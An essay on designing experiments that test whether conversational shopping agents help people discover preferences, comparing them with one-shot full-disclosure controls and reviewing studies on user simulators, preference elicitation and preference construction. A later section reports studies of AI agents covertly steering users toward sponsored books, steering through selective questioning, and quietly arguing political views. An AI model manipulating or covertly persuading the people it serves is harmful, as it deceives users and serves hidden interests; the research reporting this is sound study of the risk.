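A new agent always recommends product 1, so its true success rate is 0.8. The simulator still scores it 0.5, because it has learned that half of all conversations carry the label "purchase" and then follows whichever label it gets. An agent that always recommended product 0 would also score 0.5, so a biased simulator can hide a real difference between agents.

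The same mistake can ruin a full-disclosure control. If a researcher takes the shopper's starting profile from a complete transcript, the profile may include the plate that the shopper first asked for in the sixth message. The one-shot message then includes this preference, and the full-disclosure control becomes a complete-profile control without anyone noticing.

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three fixes:

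1. Use only information that was fixed before the conversation, such as the user's initial goal or how patient they are.
2. Generate the user's state afresh at every turn, using only what has happened so far.
3. Train the simulator with a description of the agent it is talking to, so that it learns how users respond to different agents.

They also combine the first two, giving the simulator a starting state and a rule for how that state changes. This suits a test of discovery well. The shopper could start with a colour, a price and a size, and a rule could set which features they come to want after seeing them.

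The second and third fixes worked well together in conversations about footwear. With a very terse agent that was not used to train the simulators, real people averaged 11.7 words per message, the standard simulator averaged 25.4, and the simulator with both fixes averaged 11.8.

The evidence from general chatbot conversations is weaker. Real users wrote highly detailed requests 11.5% of the time, while a simulator trained on summaries of whole conversations did so 24.5% of the time. Generating the state at every turn lowered the simulator's rate only to 21.1%, although it brought conversation length close to that of real conversations. If a simulator's opening message contains more detail than a real user's would, the opening-only baseline is too strong.

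### Comparing each model with itself

Both conditions should also use the same model. Otherwise, a strong model in conversation may beat a weak one given a complete message just because it is the stronger model.

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) uses each model's own single-turn answers as its baseline. Its conversations contain up to eight related requests, each written to make sense by itself. The model answers the last request twice, with and without the earlier conversation, and GPT-4.1 judges which answer is better. If the conversation made no difference, each answer should win about half the time.

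For nine of the ten models, the answer given in conversation won less than half the time, and Olmo 3.1 32B had the lowest rate, at 34.0%. The exception was Qwen 3 8B, at 53.2%.

| Model | Wins in conversation against GPT-4's single-turn answers | Wins in conversation against its own single-turn answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7% | 40.2% |

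A model's score against GPT-4 mostly reflects its general ability. By that measure, GPT-5 Chat looks excellent at conversation and Llama 3.1 8B looks very poor, but they do equally badly when each is compared with its own single-turn answers.

Because the last request contains everything the model needs, withheld facts can't explain these results. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies for every model, which keeps the comparison uniform but excludes any harm from a model relying on its own earlier mistakes. How much the conversational form hurts a model also depends on its training. When Graf and colleagues trained a version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 additional conversations, its win rate against itself rose from 30.1% to 42.9%, though it became worse at following precise instructions. A researcher therefore can't measure the effect of conversational form on one model and subtract it from another model's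 score.

### Which differences can stay

Some of these differences are part of what a conversation offers, such as a shop assistant being able to bring out another pair of shoes after a customer rejects the first. Removing such advantages would make the test less like the product. A designer may keep them but must then make a different claim.

| Difference left in place | What a higher conversation score can support |
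|---|---|
| The conversation allows more tries | Shoppers do better when they can reject a suggestion and get another |
| The conversational agent uses more computation or searches | The conversational system does better at its stated cost |
| The conversation takes the user a different amount of effort | The conversation gives a better result for a stated amount of the user's time |
| Only the conversation ends with a shortlist | Conversation and a shortlist together work better than a single message |
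| The two conditions use different models | One product works better than the other |

None of these results would show that the conversation helped shoppers find out what they want. Simulator leaks are different because they don't occur in real conversations, so a designer should always remove them.

The agent should be free to show and explain unfamiliar products in the conversation but not in the full-disclosure control, since this is how a shopper comes to want a carbon-fibre plate. The one-shot agent can search the same catalogue, but the shopper shouldn't see the results before writing their message.

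Researchers can also run both a matched and an unmatched comparison. Suppose a single message succeeds 40% of the time with one try and 92% with five, while a conversation with up to five tries succeeds 95% of the time. The conversation beats the single message with one try by 55 points, but 52 of those come from the extra tries, so discovery can account for at most three.

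## What happens when real people state everything at the start?

Unlike a simulated shopper, a real one has no profile to copy into a message, and has to work from memory, usually in a few minutes, and guess which details the agent will need. A full-disclosure control with people therefore measures what they manage to write down, which may be much less than they know.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this directly. They compared paragraphs that people wrote by themselves with their own method, GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which a language model questions people about their preferences.

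### Five minutes of writing or five minutes of questions

The study had 388 participants and three tasks. A model had to predict which online articles a person would want to read, when they would think it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text they would accept as email addresses. People disagree about all three, so the model had to learn something about each person.

The experiment had four steps.

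1. Participants conveyed their preferences. Some had up to five minutes to write a paragraph, with instructions to "be as detailed as possible". Others spent five minutes answering GPT-4, which asked yes/no questions, asked open questions, or made up examples for them to judge.
2. Participants gave their own verdicts on a set of test cases.
3. GPT-4 read the paragraph or the transcript and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each test case.
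4. The researchers scored each estimate by the probability it gave to the person's real answer. If GPT-4 put the chance of a yes at 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2. They then compared the average with GPT-4's score when it knew nothing about the person.

In the third step, GPT-4 made its predictions from a single prompt in both conditions, so it couldn't lose track of details over a long exchange. The GATE score is therefore closer to a recap score (R) than to an ordinary conversation score (C), although the transcript also contained GPT-4's questions.

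GATE beat the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons on the final score, which is close to what chance would give, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewards learning quickly. (The paper counts ten comparisons, although three kinds of questioning and three tasks make nine.) The yes/no questions beat the paragraphs in all three tasks, but with only 19 to 31 people for each combination of method and task, the study was too small to tell whether their lead in the bread task was real.

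GPT-4 is also long out of date. A current model would probably ask better questions, but it would also make better use of a paragraph, so this study can't show whether the gap would now be larger or smaller. The evidence about what people leave out of their paragraphs should stay relevant longer.

In the email task, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. This may be noise, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, but they also found people whose written rules didn't match their later choices. One participant wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and then accepted "user@domain.edu". This person probably knew about university addresses before the test, but wrote the first two endings that came to mind as a rule. A single follow-up question could have cleared this up without the person discovering anything new.

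Writers also overestimated how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, those in the article task rated the coverage of their own paragraphs at 5.3 on average before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. In the bread task, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. A researcher therefore can't establish full disclosure by asking participants whether they have mentioned everything. Some of the test cases may have raised issues the writers had never considered, so the drop doesn't measure how much they knew but left out.

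The questions could also have changed what people wanted. To check, Li and colleagues compared people who had written a paragraph with people who had answered GPT-4's questions, and found that similar proportions said yes to each test case. This rules out a large shift in one direction, but changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. If the questions made five people more tolerant of stealing bread and five others less tolerant, the proportion could stay the same.

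The result is also slight evidence against discovery. If GPT-4's questions had led many people to form the same new preference, they should have answered the test cases differently from the writers. GATE's advantage, where it had one, may have come mostly from getting people to express views they already held.

### What people add after seeing options

GPT-4 mostly asked questions in words, but a shopping agent can also show products. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu studied example-critiquing, an early form of showing products to learn what the user wants. The tool shows several options, the user responds with reactions such as "cheaper" or "closer to the university", and the tool adds each reaction to a list of preferences before searching again.

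A search form is the nearest thing to a one-shot control in this research. The user enters their preferences and gets a list of the closest matches. In *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006), people made accurate decisions almost three times as often with example-critiquing as with a form, with slightly more effort. This large difference combines several of the causes that a full-disclosure control should separate. The examples may have given people new preferences or reminded them of old ones, and repeated searches gave them more chances to find a good match.

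Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, examined the effect of the examples more closely. Students searched real housing offers with FlatFinder, a tool that let them state preferences on ten features, such as rent, furniture and distance to the university. One version showed the six flats that best matched the preferences the student had stated so far. The other showed three such flats and three suggestions, which were flats likely to become the best choice if the student turned out to have one more preference.

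The researchers first recorded 63 students who used the tool online.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences stated at the start | 2.39 | 2.23 |
| Preferences stated by the end | 3.04 | 3.69 |
| Rounds of searching | 2.89 | 3.00 |

With suggestions, students added more than twice as many preferences in about the same number of rounds, so the extra preferences came from what the tool showed them, not from longer use. Their opening requests contained only about 60% as many preferences as they had stated by the end, so a baseline given only the opening request can be weak with real people.

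A second study had 40 students use both versions and then look through every flat in detail to decide which one they really wanted. The researchers counted a version's result as accurate if the student had already chosen that flat with it. This is a good way to score a discovery experiment because it judges each student's earlier choices against the one they made after seeing every option.

Students who started without suggestions found their preferred flat 45% of the time, and 80% of the time after using the version with suggestions. Practice alone doesn't explain this improvement, because students who used the tools in the opposite order fell from 72% to 67% after their second search.

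Stating more preferences was also associated with better choices. Among students who had missed their preferred flat the first time, 83% of those who stated more preferences on the second attempt found it, compared with 45% of the rest. The students chose how many preferences to state, so the more motivated ones may have stated more and searched more carefully. A statistical test of whether the extra preferences explained the benefit of suggestions was inconclusive.

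Because both versions of FlatFinder were interactive, the results show that one kind of interaction worked better than another, but not what the students could have written in a single message. A student who sees an unfurnished flat may decide for the first time that they want one, or may remember that they own a bed. FlatFinder recorded the same new preference in both cases. The small sweater study by Saracay and colleagues, in which people could ask for examples before answering, is more informative on this point.

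In *The Lookahead Principle for Preference Elicitation*, the same researchers (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu) examined 100 FlatFinder logs and found that users stated 79% of their preferences when the screen showed an option that at least partly satisfied them. They took this as evidence that seeing an option prompts people to state a preference.

The figure is less impressive than it looks, because the screen always showed six flats. Suppose each flat had a one in five chance of satisfying a given preference, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the six would satisfy it is

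1 − 0.8^6 ≈ 74%.

Many preferences would therefore have matched a flat on the screen even if the flats had not influenced what the students said. The comparison between the two versions of the tool is better evidence.

### Describing the same taste twice

Another way to learn what people leave out is to have them describe their preferences again after something has jogged their memory. For *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) collected such pairs of descriptions from 153 people.

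Each person wrote a short paragraph about the films they liked and another about the films they disliked. They then named five films of each kind. The researchers showed them these lists and had them write both paragraphs again. Finally, each person rated 40 films so that the researchers could test recommendations against their ratings.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Median time, likes | 67 seconds | 152 seconds |
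| Median time, dislikes | 38 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Median length, likes | 241 characters | 205 characters |
| Median length, dislikes | 223 characters | 207 characters |

The second versions took two to four times as long to write, but they were slightly shorter and led to equally good recommendations. Thinking of ten specific films apparently didn't help people add anything a recommender could use.

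The test could hardly have detected an improvement, so this result doesn't show that the first descriptions were already complete. On films people hadn't seen, the best method using only the first descriptions scored 0.571 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranking the same films by popularity scored 0.534 and shuffling them scored 0.511, with margins of error of nearly 0.04. Using a whole description barely improved on ranking by popularity, so a few extra details in a second version wouldn't make a visible difference.

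Some of the descriptions were also very general. One person, asked about the films they liked, essentially defined the fantasy genre, and someone who hated fantasy could have written the same definition. The participants were paid contractors who had to reach a minimum length and had no film to choose at the end, so a shopper spending their own money would probably take more care.

The study doesn't test discovery through conversation either. The ten films came from the participants' own memories, so the second description could benefit from reminders but not from films they had never heard of. An experiment on discovery could have one group hold a conversation between the two descriptions while a second group spends the same time thinking of examples alone. If only the first group's descriptions improved, reminders and extra thinking time would be unlikely explanations.

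### Why people leave things out

Even small omissions can look like discovery. Consider again the shop with 64 pairs of shoes, where the opening request contains two preferences and the shopper knows two more. Suppose the shopper includes each of the other two in the full-disclosure message with probability r. Each one they include doubles the agent's chance of success, so the average score is

D = 6.25% × (1 + r)².

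This gives 25% when the shopper always includes both, 20.25% when r is 0.8, and about 14.1% when r is 0.5. A perfect conversation that brings out all four known preferences and nothing else scores 25%. It would therefore lead by almost 5 points when r is 0.8 and almost 11 when r is 0.5, even though the shopper discovered nothing.

People forget some details and leave out others because they don't realise they matter. A runner may know that their last pair of shoes wore through at the heel, but not that the agent could use this to choose a tougher sole. In their survey *Evaluating recommender systems from the user's perspective*, Pu, Chen and Hu (2012) conclude that users are unlikely to state all their preferences at first, especially for products they don't know well.

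The options people see can also narrow their attention. Viappiani and colleagues give the example of someone who searches for a cheap laptop, sees only results that weigh about three kilograms, and may never think to ask for a lighter one. This person might already have a firm preference about weight that they could state at once if asked, in which case stating it later would not count as discovering it.

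Stating preferences also takes effort. In FlatFinder, each preference took two selections and two clicks, and the designers assumed users would bother only if they expected better results. Pu and colleagues note that some early recommender systems had people rate as many as 50 items before recommending anything, which risked driving them away. They also describe an analysis of more than 5,000 users of the film site MovieLens, in which predictions improved as people rated more films, but by less and less. A person writing a long message may reasonably stop once they think another sentence won't help.

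Finally, people may mention a preference in words that a model misreads. The participant who wrote about .com addresses, for example, did mention endings. In another example, from Li and colleagues, someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis may want to follow professional tournaments or to improve their own serve. The writer knows which they mean and may not notice the ambiguity.

People sometimes misstate their preferences. Sanner and colleagues cite research on people who subscribed to certain podcasts but listened to others. Similarly, a shopper who asks for daily running shoes may really need something comfortable for walking to the bakery. Scoring the agent against what people later choose penalizes it for following such a message, while scoring it against what they wrote penalizes a conversation that uncovers the real need.

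### Helping people say more

Researchers can strengthen the control by helping the writer, as long as the help doesn't become another conversation. A checklist is the simplest way to reduce forgetting. For the running shoes, it could list size, fit, budget, colour, where the shopper runs, and what they disliked about their last pair. If conversation still gives better results, it is less likely to be because the shopper didn't think of these details.

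The checklist's headings need care because one such as "carbon-fibre plate" may introduce shoppers to a feature they have never heard of. If the checklist also explains what the plate does, they may well want it. The checklist would then cause the discovery that the researcher wanted to attribute to the conversation.

Researchers can study this problem in a second experiment that compares conversation with both an ordinary checklist and a guide to every feature in the shop. If conversation beats the checklist but only ties with the guide, it may well have helped people discover preferences, but a page of information would have done so too. A shop might still prefer conversation, since few people want to read about every feature of a shoe.

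To reduce the effect of haste, researchers can pay participants to return to their message after a break and add anything they missed. Researchers can then score both versions. They should pay for time, perhaps with a bonus if the final product suits the participant, because paying for each extra preference would encourage people to make some up. If the second version scores no higher and the test is sensitive enough to detect an improvement, haste probably wasn't the problem. A second pass won't help participants ask for features they've never heard of.

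A fixed questionnaire goes further by asking everyone the same questions in the same order. People then get the benefit of being asked, so if conversation still does better, its advantage must come from something else, such as follow-up questions, explanations or examples. The search form that Viappiani and colleagues compared with example-critiquing was roughly this kind of control.

Li and colleagues included something similar in their article task. Two further groups, 61 people in total, said whether they would read a series of existing news articles. The researchers chose the articles at random for one group and to cover a range of subjects for the other, without adapting them to earlier answers. GPT-4's questions, especially the open ones, led to significantly better predictions. This suggests that a fixed set of questions isn't always enough. But the advantage may have had little to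 do with GPT-4's ability to adapt, because an open question about someone's hobbies also collects more information than a yes or no to a headline. A fixed list of open questions would have separated the two explanations.

Questionnaires can also lead people to state preferences they don't have. Viappiani and colleagues describe a student who wants a cheap, unfurnished home within ten minutes of the university and doesn't care whether it is a studio or an apartment. When a form asks which type she wants, she picks "apartment" because apartments are usually unfurnished. The best match then changes from a studio five minutes away for 600 francs to a worse option, an apartment that is 14 minutes away or costs 800 francs.

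Such an answer lowers the full-disclosure score and makes conversation look better than it should. Every question therefore needs options for "no preference" and "I don't know", and the form should include space to explain each answer. The student could then write that she already has furniture. Participants can also mark each statement as a firm requirement, a mild preference or an example, which might have prevented the confusion over .com addresses.

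None of these remedies guarantees that a person has stated everything, but researchers can estimate how much is missing. After participants finish their unaided message, researchers can ask them direct questions about ordinary features and count how many of the answers were already in the message. If shoppers can answer ten such questions and their messages already answered eight, r is about 0.8. Researchers should ask these questions before the shoppers see any products, and leave out features that need explaining. The estimate is probably too high because it covers only the subjects the researchers thought to ask about.

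### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated users have fewer of these problems, which makes them convenient but potentially misleading. The simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested gave more information at the start than people did, which strengthens the opening-only baseline. A simulated full-disclosure message is also designed to include everything, which a person's message rarely does.

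These differences make one-shot conditions look better in simulations than they would with people. But simulators also continue conversations that a person would have abandoned, which makes multi-turn conditions look better too. The net effect on C − D could therefore be positive or negative.

Seshadri and colleagues show that people may fail to pass on information even when they have it in writing. Their participants, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, read instructions for customer-service tasks and then chatted with an agent to complete them. Simulated users did the same tasks with the same agent. The researchers also judged who was responsible for the failure in 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users.

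| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| User messages that contained a question | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| User messages with polite phrases | 39.2% | 19.9% |
| Failures due to the user | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Failures due to the agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |

Seshadri and colleagues attribute the higher share of user failures among real people to ambiguity, misunderstandings and partly followed instructions. They didn't count how many of the required facts each user disclosed, so this is only indirect evidence about disclosure. It may also exaggerate the problem, because the participants were returning imaginary parcels, and people are likely to remember more about an order they paid for themselves.

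Simulators make some tasks look easier and others harder. On tasks that the agent never completed in five runs with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants from the United States. Part of this difference is probably luck, because the researchers chose the tasks based on those five runs, and the agent would have completed some of them in a sixth. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

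The mismatch between simulated and real users also depends on who the real users are. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged across difficulty levels, the gap between its success rates with simulated and real users was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A researcher therefore can't correct simulated scores by subtracting the same amount for everyone. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the mismatch for some groups, but a less polite simulator may still remember every detail.

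Li and colleagues also repeated their experiment with simulated people. Methods that did well with real participants generally did well with simulated ones in the article and email tasks, but not in the bread task. In the email task, each simulated person had an exact pattern that valid addresses must match. The simulated person could have put the whole pattern in one message and would never have contradicted it, unlike the participant who accepted a .edu address. A simulation can therefore be quite useful for ranking ways of asking questions but unreliable for estimating how much a real person would leave out of a written message.

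Researchers who rely on simulators can run the full-disclosure control twice. In the first run, the simulated shopper states everything in its starting profile. In the second, it leaves out details as often as real shoppers do, based on an estimate of r from a small human study. In the 64-pair shop, with r at 0.8, the first control would score 25% and the second about 20%. A conversation that scored 23% would do better than the message a typical shopper writes, but would not be evidence of discovery.

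## Did the conversation discover the preference or create it?

A conversation might lead to a better purchase even if the full-disclosure message contained everything the shopper knew and both agents had the same budget and number of tries. In this example, the improvement comes from the carbon-fibre plate, which the shopper wanted by the end but hadn't written in the message. This could have happened in four ways.

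1. The shopper remembered it. They once borrowed a friend's plated shoes and liked them, but forgot about it until the agent mentioned soles.
2. The shopper recognised it. They had always liked springy shoes but didn't know that a plate could produce this feeling.
3. The shopper formed the preference from new facts. They had no opinion about soles, learned what a plate does and costs, and decided it was worth having.
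4. The agent led them to it. It praised plates, and could have made the same shopper want thick cushioning by praising that instead.

Remembering is late disclosure, while recognising and forming are discovery. Steering, the fourth, is hard to classify because it also fits the definition of discovery. The shopper ends up with a preference they couldn't have stated at the start. Forming is also hard to separate from steering, since the agent chooses which facts to present.

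Remembering and recognising may be very common. In *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), 28 business students looking for a summer internship spent a week thinking about what they wanted from one, then sent in a list. They then saw 29 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them and matched these to their own lists. They ticked 14.8 on average, but their own lists had covered only 6.8 of them. On a nine-point scale, they rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 and those they had listed at 7.4. They rated a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, at just 2.9, so they weren't approving everything they saw.

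If shoppers were as forgetful as the students, they would mention only about 46% of the preferences they already held, and this forgetting alone would give the conversation a lead of almost 12 points in the 64-pair shop. But the students may have formed some of the extra objectives as they read them. For example, a student could have had "Is challenging" in mind for months, or could have found it appealing only on reading it.

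### Constructed and stable preferences

Someone can recognise a preference only if they already had it. Fischhoff (1991), in *Value Elicitation*, notes that the fields that ask people about their values assume very different things about what people have available to report, so researchers risk reading too much or too little into the answers. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that consumers can process only so much information and often have no well-defined preferences, so they construct preferences to suit the task.

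Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, retells a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research on preferences mostly supports the third umpire's view, that people construct their preferences when asked for them.

Much of his evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people rank the same options differently depending on how a researcher asks. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets such as this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

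- The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average:

(11 × 12 − 24)/12 = (2 × 79 − 10 × 5)/12 = 9.

The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. In Slovic's explanation, people asked about price focus on the amounts of money, so they start from the 79 chips and don't adjust far enough for the poor odds. An evaluator who asks shoppers which pair they want may get a different scoring key from one who asks what they would pay for each.

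The opposing view is that people have stable preferences, which a good method can uncover. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that context affects choices but argues that much of the evidence that preferences are constructed reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values. A shopper can't tell from the label how firm a "medium" pillow is, so they compare it with the pillows next to it. They may still have a stable liking for a certain firmness, which they'll notice after a night's sleep. According to the commentary *The Synthesis of Preference*, Simonson also argues that experimenters often use methods that make construction effects especially likely to appear.

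Slovic's own review contains some support for this criticism. Two teams eliminated preference reversals in market experiments that used repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But penalties may teach people to be consistent without revealing what they wanted all along. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, argues that stable preferences are compatible with construction. A runner with the same sore knees and the same budget will tend to reach the same conclusion each time, even when working it out afresh.

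Whether the conversation discovers a preference or creates it probably varies by feature. The shoe width a shopper wants may depend on their feet, regardless of what an agent says, while their view on carbon-fibre plates is easier to influence. Some answers may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes constructed preferences from "non-attitudes", where a person answers a question without having an underlying view. "Sure, a plate sounds good" may be an answer of this kind.

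### How far an agent can move people

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured steering in two experiments with 2,012 frequent readers of e-books. Each participant chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chat agent powered by one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so sponsored books were no more likely than others to suit a reader, and a reader choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

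| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

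Replacing search with chat made no significant difference by itself. Telling the agent to persuade people, with the interface unchanged, raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points, and most participants didn't notice. The accuracy figures count people who noticed no bias as zero.

An agent can also steer a shopper without praising any product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping agent that asks about the feature on which a sponsored product excels. The shopper answers truthfully but never gets to mention another feature they care about more, and the agent bases its recommendation faithfully on those answers. The paper tests this with synthetic data, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often real shoppers lose out.

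How much a conversation changes someone's opinion depends on whether the subject comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered voters a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided the voters into three groups for the next eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

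The open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, which equals a 21-point swing if support for a basic income of $1,500 a month counts as a vote in favour. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted them by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one point. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create openings, 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A shopping agent doesn't have this problem, because shoppers come to talk about the product.

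### Which preferences should the evaluator use?

In the running example, the purchase made after the conversation includes a plate but is otherwise the same as the one made after full disclosure. If the scoring key contains only the three preferences the shopper held beforehand, both purchases score 1. The conversation can't score higher than full disclosure, because the key leaves out anything the shopper discovered.

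If the scoring key contains the four preferences the shopper held after the conversation, the conversation scores 1 and full disclosure scores 0.75. The margin would be the same if the agent had talked the shopper into wanting glow-in-the-dark laces. An agent that influences the key can improve its score by changing what the shopper wants instead of finding better shoes.

When real people are split into separate groups, judging each shopper by their own final preferences can favor the one-shot group. A one-shot shopper who has never heard of plates will be content with three satisfied preferences out of three and score 1, while someone who learned about ten features and got eight of them scores 0.8. Both groups therefore need a key that doesn't depend on which condition they were in, and researchers have four main alternatives.

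Researchers can ask shoppers how they like the shoes after a month of running. The answers reflect experience with the product, but the shoppers never tried the pair they didn't buy. The reply to Simonson also points out that constructing a preference can influence the experience itself, so a runner who heard a great deal about plates may enjoy plated shoes more.

Satisfaction is also a poor test for steering. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their book or exchange it for $1. The share who kept it ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across conditions, with no significant differences, so steered participants valued their books about as much as the others. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in the persuasion conditions and 1.2 points in the search condition.

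Researchers can ask about the preference again some time after the conversation and the choice are over. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had 28 students rate features of jobs and then choose between two imaginary offers. One had a private office and a short commute, the other a higher salary and more holiday. Immediately after the choice, the students' ratings had shifted in favour of the job they picked. A week later, the attractiveness ratings had returned to their original levels, and in a second experiment with 82 students they did so within 15 minutes.

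One change lasted longer. The importance students gave to the features on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8, and was still only 4.8 after a week. Even so, a questionnaire at the checkout could easily record a preference that choosing had produced and that the shopper wouldn't hold the next time they bought shoes.

Both groups can read the same balanced guide to every feature, look through the stock, and then choose the pair they want. The evaluator compares this choice with each agent's earlier purchase. The FlatFinder study made a similar comparison after students had inspected every flat. Showing people the range of each feature before they choose should make their stated preferences less sensitive to irrelevant context (Carlson and Bond, 2006).

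But someone has to decide what makes a guide balanced, and reading it may not undo what an agent said ten minutes earlier. Giving the guide to a separate group that never talks to the agent avoids this carry-over. If 30% of that group wants a plate and 70% of the shoppers who talked to the agent do, the agent did much more than supply the facts in the guide. This comparison can't show which shoppers the agent steered.

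Each simulated shopper in the study by Saracay and colleagues has a target item, and a conversation succeeds only if the shopper ends up picking it. The agent can't change the target, so it gains nothing by promoting something else. But a fixed target assumes that the conversation discovers the preference rather than creating it. These shoppers also never revise a preference once they form it. Kim and colleagues, who built a user simulator for *DiscoverLLM*, similarly assume that users are already disposed towards whatever they discover. Such simulations can test how well an agent brings out a preference, but not whether it would have talked a real person into one.

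For studies with real people, a choice made after neutral information and a delay of at least a week seems the best of these options. The choice should be real, with money or a product at stake. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the effects of AI conversations on attitudes were uncorrelated with their effects on behaviour, such as signing a petition. What shoppers say about plates may therefore be a poor guide to what they buy.

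### Tests that separate the explanations

No single test can distinguish all four explanations, but each can eliminate something.

| Test | Informative result | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one-shot users headings and warn them that they have missed something | They still don't mention the plate | Forgetting that a simple reminder would fix | Deeper forgetting, recognition, formation, steering |
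| Randomise which options or facts the agent shows | Shoppers want the plate more often when they see it | That they would have asked for it anyway | A prompted memory, recognition, formation, steering |
| Give one-shot users the same facts without dialogue | They want the plate just as often | That the preference required a conversation | All four, because a page can also remind or persuade |
| Use agents with opposite leanings | Equal numbers want the plate | Steering through the agent's leaning | Memory, recognition, formation, and influence the agents share |
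| Retest after a delay | The preference remains | A brief shift around the time of choice | All four, including lasting persuasion |

The first test is easy to run, and there is evidence that it helps. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they saw category names or when the researchers challenged them to do better and warned them that important objectives were missing. Showing them sample objectives was less effective. To test for recognition, researchers can show a separate group a list of features and ask which ones they already had a view about. The list should include a few invented features to catch people who tick everything.

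For the randomised test, an agent might show half the shoppers a plated shoe and the other half a shoe with extra cushioning. If 50% of the first group and 10% of the second want a plate at the end, showing the plated shoe instead of the cushioned one raised the share who want a plate by 40 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues instead randomised which books their agents promoted. This is better for detecting steering, because promotion was the only systematic difference between sponsored books and the rest.

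Giving people the same facts without dialogue is hard because a conversation adapts to each person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared persuasive conversations on British political issues with a 200-word message written by the same model. The conversations were 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The static message therefore achieved about two-thirds of the conversations' effect. The remaining third could be due to better-chosen facts, more facts or social pressure. To separate these explanations, researchers could give each person in the one-shot group a page of the facts that the agent told a randomly chosen person in the conversation group.

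Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, came closer to a fair comparison. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire on the same broad topics, or without help, and analysed the 323 who completed the study properly. After two weeks, progress on a seven-point scale averaged 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 without help. The difference between the coach and the questionnaire was not significant.

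The coach led to much more specific goals, which scored 2.04 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.85 for the questionnaire. Greater specificity alone doesn't show that people had found out what they wanted, and the researchers found no difference between the groups in how far people pursued their goals for their own reasons. People who had talked to the coach felt more accountable for their progress and were more satisfied than those who had filled in the questionnaire, though the difference in satisfaction was no longer significant after two weeks.

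The most direct test of steering uses two agents with opposite leanings. One recommends plates and the other advises against them, both using only accurate facts, and the researcher randomly assigns shoppers between them. Suppose 70% of shoppers want a plate after talking to the first agent and 20% after talking to the second. If nobody does the opposite of what an agent suggests, then 20% of shoppers would want a plate either way, 30% wouldn't want one either way, and 50% would follow the agent. If some shoppers do the opposite, the share who follow the agent is higher than 50%.

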